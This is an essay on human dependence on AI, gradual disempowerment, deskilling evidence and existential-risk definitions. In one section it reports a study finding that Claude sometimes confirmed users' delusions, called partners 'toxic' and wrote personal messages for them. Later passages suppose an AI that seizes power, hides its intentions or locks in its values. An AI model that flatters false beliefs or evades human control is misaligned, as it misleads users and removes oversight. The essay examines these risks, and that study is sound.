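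In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 65.8% of participants said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose to decide themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another human to. Admiration for politicians does not explain these answers, since 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. At least 45% of every demographic group accepted the explanation that people should make the decision because "we humans are the ones affected", which would apply even to a perfect machine.

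## The case that this is ordinary automation

Fears of enfeeblement and lost leverage, like hopes of a benevolent machine ruler, assume that machines will one day be able to run everything. Some sceptics doubt this, and others think that relying on such machines would be much like relying on tractors and power stations. Most of them expect AI to change work a great deal, but they think people will direct the change, as they did with earlier machines.

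### Food, electricity and writing

Hardly anyone in a rich country could grow enough food to survive a winter, or restore a power grid after a blackout. People have depended on others for such things for generations, and few would change places with a medieval peasant. When people specialise, each learning one kind of work and relying on others for the rest, they lose some skills but have time to gain others. A surgeon has time to learn to operate because other people produce her food. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith notes that nearly everyone once did the same few farming tasks, while people now do a much wider variety of work, including jobs that did not exist in 1950, such as dance therapist. Automation has not made people poorer either. After inflation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974.

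The fear of losing skills is ancient. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that when the Egyptian god Theuth invented writing, King Thamus predicted it would "produce forgetfulness", because people who relied on it would stop practising their memory. He was partly right, since few people today could recite an epic poem. But writing preserved far more than anyone could memorise. Thamus also told Theuth that his affection for writing made him a poor judge of its effects, and critics could say the same of AI companies.

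The main reply is that earlier dependence was on other people. The surgeon and the farmers need each other, so each has some leverage. She can also buy from a rival farm or vote for a party that promises cheaper food. People also keep the knowledge of how to farm. If every dairy farmer in her country retired tomorrow, farmers abroad could train new ones. Tractors and writing did not change this, because people still designed, built and repaired the tractors, and still had to use what they read. If machines grew the food, maintained themselves and needed nothing from the surgeon, she would have nobody to bargain with and perhaps nobody to learn from.

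This reply makes dependence on people sound safer than it has been. Armies have starved besieged cities, and governments have cut off their neighbours' gas. A machine with no hostile motives could be a more reliable supplier than a foreign government, as long as somebody could overrule or replace it. The comparison with earlier specialisation also fits partial automation quite well, because while people build, own and inspect the machines, relying on AI still means relying on those people. The comparison no longer fits once machines take over that work too.

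### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known account of why this would take a long time. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI may transform society but remains a tool that people can and should control, and they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

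Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new capability affects society only after companies turn it into products, people try them, and organisations change how they work. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan traces the steps from language models to AI code editors, then to individuals making simple apps, and finally to highly personalised software. The later steps tend to be slow because they depend on habits, budgets and agreement between people. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

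Concern about safety causes some of the delay. The two men examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple methods that were decades old, according to a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

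Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which controlling AI becomes a growing part of most people's jobs. Somebody would audit and monitor the system that runs the trams and step in when necessary, so the town council could get its road back. But people who only watch a reliable machine gradually lose the ability to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

The AI Futures Project's reply, co-written by Scott Alexander, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without needing a hospital's approval. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) prefer an American Medical Association survey, which found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024,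 up from 11% the year before. Much of their other use was routine, such as transcribing notes. The figures may differ partly because the two sources count different things as clinical decisions. But if doctors can start consulting AI on their own, people can become dependent on it before any institution has considered whether they should.

The two sides also disagree about whether there is a limit to how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies could not safely let them learn by trial and error. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, and better AI could need less.

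Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be slow, it will not necessarily be safe, because gradual disempowerment would look much like ordinary adoption while it happened. Slow adoption gives people many chances to refuse, but those chances only help if people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, describing their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

### Why a worse worker still gets hired

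Smith thinks people could still have plenty of well-paid work even if machines became better than them at every task, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less by doing it than someone else would. In Smith's example, an AI can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value if used for electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and let the human see the patients.

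A second example, with invented figures, shows how this affects wages. In an hour, a machine can produce 60 circuit designs or give 12 haircuts. Ines, a hairdresser, can produce one design or give two haircuts. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to give one haircut it could produce five designs, while Ines could produce only half a design in the time she takes. Together they produce the most if she cuts hair and the machine designs circuits.

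However, her customers can always rent the machine instead. It cuts hair six times as fast as she does, so her hourly rate can't be more than a sixth of the machine's.

| Invented figures, crowns | Machines are scarce | Machines are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of machine time | 60 | 6 |
| Highest price Ines can charge for a haircut | 5 | 0.50 |
| Most she can earn in an hour | 10 | 1 |
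| What she must earn in an hour to live | 4 | 4 |

When machines are plentiful, Ines can't live on her wages, although her comparative advantage is the same. A machine could still make five circuit designs in the time it takes to give a haircut. An hour's work could still buy her as many designs as before, but she needs food, which has not become cheaper. If a machine is *k* times as fast as a person at the person's best task, wages can cover living costs only if an hour of machine time costs at least *k* times the hourly wage the person needs. For Ines, machine time would have to cost at least 24 crowns an hour.

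The dispute is therefore about whether machine time will stay expensive compared with food, land and energy. Smith thinks it could, because computing power is always limited and a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it. But he admits that AI could take energy and land that people need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their owners still got rid of them once the land under city stables was worth more for other uses. When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had said only that good jobs for everyone were possible, and he favoured some legal limit on data centres.

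Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He starts from a standard model in which output is ALᵃKᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. A competitive market pays a worker what one more worker would add, which is aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labour grows, and AI that can do any job adds to labour. If *a* is 0.6, for example, a tenfold increase in labour with no other change cuts wages by about 60%. Barnett expects AI to increase capital and improve technology too, so wages might rise for many years. But technology must eventually reach physical limits, and he thinks scarce land and energy would then push wages down. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

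He adds that people might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, although they would then depend on whoever paid them. A good wage would not prevent comfortable dependence either. Ines could be rich and still have no say over the trams, and she would have little leverage because her customers could rent the machine instead. Smith also worries that jobs could move back and forth between people and machines. If machines took over medicine for ten years and were then moved to more valuable work, the medical schools would have declined in the meantime.

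### The word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that the word "superhuman" encourages people to devalue human agency, whether the speaker is selling AI or warning against it. At a conference in September 2023, she challenged Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns of losing control to superhuman AI. She asked how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. But she agrees with Bengio that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure is dangerous and that society urgently needs to govern it better.

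Vallor's argument is a useful warning about handing work over to AI. People who think of a judge's work as problem-solving will more easily believe that the best problem-solver should do it. But if a judge should also understand what a sentence will mean to the person serving it, an AI that is "dark inside", as she puts it, could do only part of the job.

However, a machine does not need feelings to run a region's transport. If Vallor persuaded everyone to stop using the word "superhuman", the councillors still could not reopen their road. One can define superintelligence by what a machine does, without deciding whether it experiences anything. Some of her description is also out of date. In 2024 she wrote that AI tools can "answer the questions we choose to ask", but AI agents now carry out long projects and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. These achievements do not show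 that the agents are conscious, so they do not refute her main point.

### What changed in 2026

Other sceptical claims are easier to test. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because skilled humans were already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. In the second quarter of that year, a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI forecasters by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is far too small to rule out luck. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), published while an AI was leading the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest.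 AI can no longer be called bad at forecasting, but a tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and is what one would expect if both sides had reached the limit.

The possibility that AI could improve itself is a bigger problem for the sceptics. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers were nowhere close to this, although they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan was defending their framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurred. There are signs of progress towards it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the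 acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a revised position in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and want to measure its progress towards self-improvement. Only the last is much of a concession, since the original essay had already compared AI to electricity. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. If AI found new drugs much faster, for instance, clinical trials would still take years. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who want to protect institutions exactly as they are.

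The claim that better AI does not immediately transform the world has held up fairly well. Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers and release products only moderately faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with records of internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. The forecasts overestimated the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

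But the obstacles to AI are often also points where people can refuse it. Kapoor and colleagues want to make drug testing faster, which could save many lives, but a regulator that automates its checks has fewer chances to refuse. Narayanan calls the human bottleneck "essential for remaining in control" and wants governments to regulate fully autonomous self-improvement, which he thinks could upset the balance between people and AI. Companies and countries racing one another will be tempted to remove the human bottleneck.

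## Does relying on AI weaken skill and judgement?

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people will audit and correct AI, which people can do only if they can still tell good work from bad. To test whether people keep this ability, researchers have begun letting them use AI and then measuring how well they perform without it.

People can lose a skill or never learn it. A surgeon who stops operating may get worse at it, which researchers call deskilling. A student who always has help may never learn to operate. The surgeon can probably regain the skill with practice, but the student would still have to learn it. Most evidence about experts comes from medicine, and most evidence about learners comes from schoolwork and programming.

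### Doctors without their assistant

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark possible growths. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The system then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

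The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it.

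The main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the study had no record of how long they spent looking. Allowing for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. But even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

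Budzyń and colleagues instead take the 25.3% as a sign that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

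| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after using AI as before. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two, so a small loss remains possible.

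Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors' problem was probably closer to a lapse of attention than to a lost skill. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last stages, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of those seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

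A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. A commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but the doctors also gained three years of practice, which could again have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

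Even if doctors will always have AI, they need to keep their own skill to supervise it well, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about plant operators. In one of the expert reactions collected by the Science Media Centre (2025), some people would dismiss the loss of skill ("who cares if more cancer is identified"), while others would worry that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

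### Learners who ask for answers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in maths lessons at Turkish high schools. Some students practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and others with a version that gave hints instead of full solutions to help them learn. Students with the plain chatbot did better during practice but worse afterwards without it, while the version that gave hints largely avoided this harm, according to the summary in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*. The students took their tests soon after practising, so the experiment can't show whether those who fell behind later caught up.

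Adults seem to respond in a similar way. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning and everyone faced three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

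This comparison was not quite fair. The researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but some people in the AI group could have passed by copying from the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, therefore tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group getting 71% right and the others 77%. People who had used AI still skipped slightly more problems, but this could have been chance. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, the AI group got 76% right without help, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more questions.

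The harm in the second experiment was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in the problems.

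People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, and a difference in practice may explain much of the gap. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen similar problems, while those who copied AI's answers had not. Participants were also paid whether or not their answers were correct, so those who had watched AI do the work might reasonably have stopped trying. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

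*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment with 52 programmers. All had at least a year's experience of the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

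The programmers without AI scored 4.15 points more on average, out of 27. This difference of 0.74 standard deviations is large for a lesson of about half an hour. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by making mistakes and working out what had gone wrong. That group typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

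Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or repair their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
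| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them, so the table can't prove that asking about concepts protects learning, but it fits what Liu and colleagues found about hints. The people who asked only about concepts also learned without taking much longer than those who let the AI take over.

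The participants had little reason to learn Trio, because they received a flat fee of $150 and the researchers told them to finish as fast as they could. Programmers who needed the library for their jobs might have paid more attention, and several in the AI group said afterwards that they wished they had. But the temptation to use AI was strong. In an early pilot, 35% of those supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after the researchers gave stricter instructions.

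Some experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. The ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, and about as much as the group with tutors' hints. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes an AI learning environment whose users learned 0.56 standard deviations more in the short term than people with a plain assistant. The environment had no clear advantage over a chatbot set up to act as a teacher. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, disadvantaged students used an AI mentor that was not allowed to give answers, and the researchers concluded that it helped them manage their own learning. These studies mostly compare AI teaching with worse teaching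 or none, so they don't contradict the finding that copying answers teaches people little.

Evidence from ordinary working life is harder to interpret. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code once they lost access. That suggests they could still program, and that the ChatGPT of 2023 had been hindering them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students score much higher on assignments, where they can use AI, than in supervised exams, where they can't. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't measure how much AI has affected their learning.

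### Handing over judgement

Judgement is harder to test than fractions because questions such as whether to leave a husband or trust a colleague often have no agreed right answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, therefore looked for conversations in which people seemed to be letting an AI decide such questions for them.

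They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a councillor asks an AI about reopening the old road over the hill. If it convinces her that a sound bridge is about to collapse, it has distorted her beliefs. If it nudges her into ranking quiet above her neighbours' convenience, when she cares more about her neighbours, it has distorted her value judgement. If she has the facts and her priorities straight but, being short of time, reads out a speech by the AI that argues for something else, it has distorted her action.

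This definition of disempowerment is narrower than a loss of influence over society. A prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. The woman in the warm flat can be too, if she knows that machines run everything and really doesn't mind. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Under their definition, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, know what she values or act on those values.

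The researchers had Anthropic's models read 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and rate each for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They rated potential rather than actual distortion because a transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they do afterwards. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred at a severe level in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 0.076%, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

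In the worst cases about beliefs, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that they were under surveillance or were prophets. It more often agreed with existing beliefs than made something up. In the cases about values, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" when asked for a verdict. In the cases about action, it wrote people's romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

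To track changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. An increase in conversations on personal subjects can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those subjects. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the mix of people who leave them may have changed. For example, as models improve, fewer people complain about simple failures, so personal conversations may make up a larger share of the rated ones. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

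Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, whichever of the three kinds of distortion was involved. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that was not really theirs, largely because the researchers recognised such cases by signs of regret. Some users wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". People can apparently notice when they have acted out of character, but someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to complain. This is another reason, besides Elster's, to be cautious about treating contentment as evidence that people are well served.

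The ratings also matter because companies use people's preferences to train AI. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged the kind of answer they were worried about.

The study has no comparison group, which limits it as evidence that AI weakens judgement. Someone who asks Claude whether to shower or eat first may have been just as indecisive before, and may once have asked her sister. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether anyone's judgement got worse. The ratings are also rough. The researchers report that over 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still disagree a good deal. The study does show that a small proportion of people, who may add up to a large number,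 let AI settle questions that they could be expected to settle themselves.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes teaching people to resist this by first letting an AI mislead them in small ways, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Komissarov noticed that students in his courses became more discriminating after AI errors caused them trouble, but he has not measured the effect.

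### Go and chess after the machines won

Professional players of Go, a board game about controlling territory with stones, have lived with superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Strong programs soon became available to everyone, so professionals could ask for the best move in any position.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The researchers used one such program to compare human moves from decades of professional games with the moves it would have chosen. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. One would expect to see a decline in Go if the mere existence of a better machine made experts worse.

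This evidence also has weaknesses. All professionals gained access to such programs at about the same time, so there was no similar group without them for comparison. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the openings the programs play most often, although a player who does that has still learned something. A few people also became discouraged. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an opponent he could not defeat.

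Chess players have had longer to adjust, since IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A phone can now beat any human. Yet professionals train with programs every day, and spectators still watch human games despite mistakes that a program would avoid.

### Practice, feedback and a reason to improve

A Go professional can study with a program, but the rules of a match require her to choose every move herself. The programmers who asked the AI only about concepts also wrote their own code. People who copied an answer about fractions, or had the AI write everything, did not practise the skill that the researchers then tested. Keeping a skill therefore seems to depend more on whether people still do the task themselves than on whether they use AI.

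They also need to find out when they are wrong. After a game, a program can show a Go player which move lost her the lead. A programmer whose code fails gets an error message. But a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually hears nothing about it, and the patient may develop cancer years later or never. AI could give doctors this feedback, but the systems in the Polish and Norwegian clinics marked the screen while the doctor was still looking. A clinic could instead let the doctor inspect a stretch of bowel first and then show the AI's marks. None of the colonoscopy studies tested this. Attempting the task first may not be essential, since the two programmers who got the code first and asked questions later had the best scores, but two people are too few to settle the matter.

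The remaining difference is whether people have a reason to get better. Go professionals compete for prizes and rank. The people doing fractions had no such incentive, and the programmers had an incentive to rush, so these experiments may exaggerate what would happen to people who need a skill for their work. But motivation can't explain why the doctors in Poland appeared to get worse and those in Norway didn't, since both groups had patients whose lives might depend on their skill.

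Go and chess provide only limited evidence about comfortable dependence. People keep improving at these games because the rules exclude machines and the public wants to watch humans. Water engineers have no such competitions. The Go players show that people can learn a great deal from a superior machine, but Russell's prediction concerns the much larger number of skills that people keep up mainly because somebody has to use them.

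### Whole societies and later generations

None of these studies followed people who had grown up with AI that could do everything they were learning to do, let alone people whose teachers had grown up that way. The experiments with fractions lasted about 15 minutes, and even the Norwegian trial took less than four years. The Polish doctors had trained decades before the AI was introduced, and the programmers already knew Python.

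A small loss of skill could add up over generations. If each generation passed on 90% of what it knew (an invented figure), about 59% would be left after five generations. But schools and employers would probably notice long before then. They could bring back supervised exams, require hours of unaided practice or forbid AI for beginners. An experiment that gives people a chatbot for an afternoon can't show whether a society would correct the loss or let it continue, because schools and employers don't change their rules during the experiment.

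Because societies rely on specialists, adding up individual losses of skill would be misleading. A country could lose most of its skill at detecting adenomas and remain safe if enough experts stayed in practice. But if the few hundred people who understood its power grid retired without successors, it could be helpless even with high average skill. Taking back control depends on whether enough people can do each essential job, and none of these studies measures that.

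They also don't measure what people learn instead. Someone who no longer writes code may become better at deciding what a program should do, but a quiz about Trio would show only the coding knowledge they had lost. On the other hand, the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used a chat assistant that responded only when asked. AI agents now complete whole projects on their own. This leaves people with less to practise on, and Shen and Tamkin expect it to reduce learning further.

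Liu and colleagues describe their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. That description overstates the link, because gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to lose a skill. The results bear more directly on Russell's worry that people will lose the will to learn, since some participants stopped trying. But skipping a fraction problem in an online study that pays $2.60 is very different from a whole country giving up engineering.

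Researchers could get better evidence by following pupils from schools that restrict AI and from schools that don't, and testing both groups without AI every few years. But families would choose between the schools, and the pupils would all use AI at home and later at work, so the groups would become harder to compare as they grew up. It would also take about thirty years to find out what those pupils managed to teach their own children.

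## Is comfortable dependence as bad as extinction?

Losing a skill or losing control matters more if nobody can ever regain it. Philosophers who study existential risks, which threaten humanity's entire future, therefore ask whether a loss is permanent as well as how many people it kills. Some of their definitions could put extinction in the same class as a future in which people are well fed but can never again direct their own affairs.

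### A ruined future with people in it

In 2002, Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as one that either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and this became the field's standard definition. In 2013, he divided such catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that physics allows. The third is flawed realisation, in which they reach it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which they reach it with good prospects and then lose those prospects.

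A world run by Williamson's humanoids, who ban anything dangerous, would probably stagnate. If the machines instead developed every possible technology and used it for something worthless, while keeping people comfortable, that would be what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation. Bostrom does not define his classes by who is in charge, so a civilisation like Banks's Culture, where people live for centuries and enjoy themselves, might not be a catastrophe in his sense unless self-rule is a large part of what makes a future good.

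Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes three kinds of existential catastrophe, which are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord sorts these dystopias by who wants them. In the first kind, nobody does, but people can't coordinate to get out. Gradual disempowerment might end this way. In the second, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else, as the owners of the only superintelligent army could. In the third, most people mistakenly want a world that falls far short of what they could have had. His examples of the third kind include a society that never notices a serious injustice, and one whose members deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

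A handover that went wrong could produce a dystopia that people want. Ord would still call the world of the contented woman in the warm flat a dystopia, because he compares it with what humanity could have achieved. This standard is demanding, and it is odd to call a town "terrible" when incomes there rise every year. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat permanent disempowerment as a possible existential catastrophe even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Extensive automation is not enough to meet their definition, because the loss of influence must also be great enough to curtail humanity's potential. They accept that deciding this involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

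### What would make it permanent

An AI ruler would not need an heir and could check its values against copies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that institutions run by advanced AI could therefore lock in a detailed set of values and pursue it for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

Still, anyone who predicts lock-in has to explain what would prevent a recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that it never will. People who had been powerless for two centuries might regain control in the third if the machines broke down and people survived, or if rival machines needed human allies.

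Extinction is certain to last, but it is harder to bring about than dependence. People live all over the world, and some rely much less than others on power grids and shops. An AI that destroyed every government and bank would still need some other way to kill the survivors. Dependence may be easy to reach but difficult to make permanent.

### Sudden and gradual routes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which come from an abrupt event such as a superintelligence seizing power, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms leave a society unable to survive a shock.

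Her distinction is about how an outcome comes about, not what the outcome is. A superintelligence could seize power in a week and then keep everyone comfortable, and a society that weakened over fifty years could end in extinction. However, a risk assessment that looks only for disasters will miss some of the ways people could lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two parts. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the probability that it leads to a permanent loss. The second is the probability of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment may belong entirely to the second part, so an assessor who leaves that part out treats its probability as zero.

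| | Extinction caused by AI | Comfortable dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to people | Everyone dies | They live, perhaps very well, but can't direct their society |
| Must the AI be misaligned? | No, since people could use obedient AI as a weapon, but misalignment is the usual fear | No, since competition between users of obedient AI could be enough |
| Speed | Possibly days, possibly a long decline | Probably decades, unless machines seize power |
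| Warning signs | Perhaps few, if a machine hides its intentions | Many, but most of them look like progress |
| Who would object | Almost everyone | Many people beforehand, perhaps few afterwards |
| Recovery | Impossible | Possible only if the machines allow it or fail |

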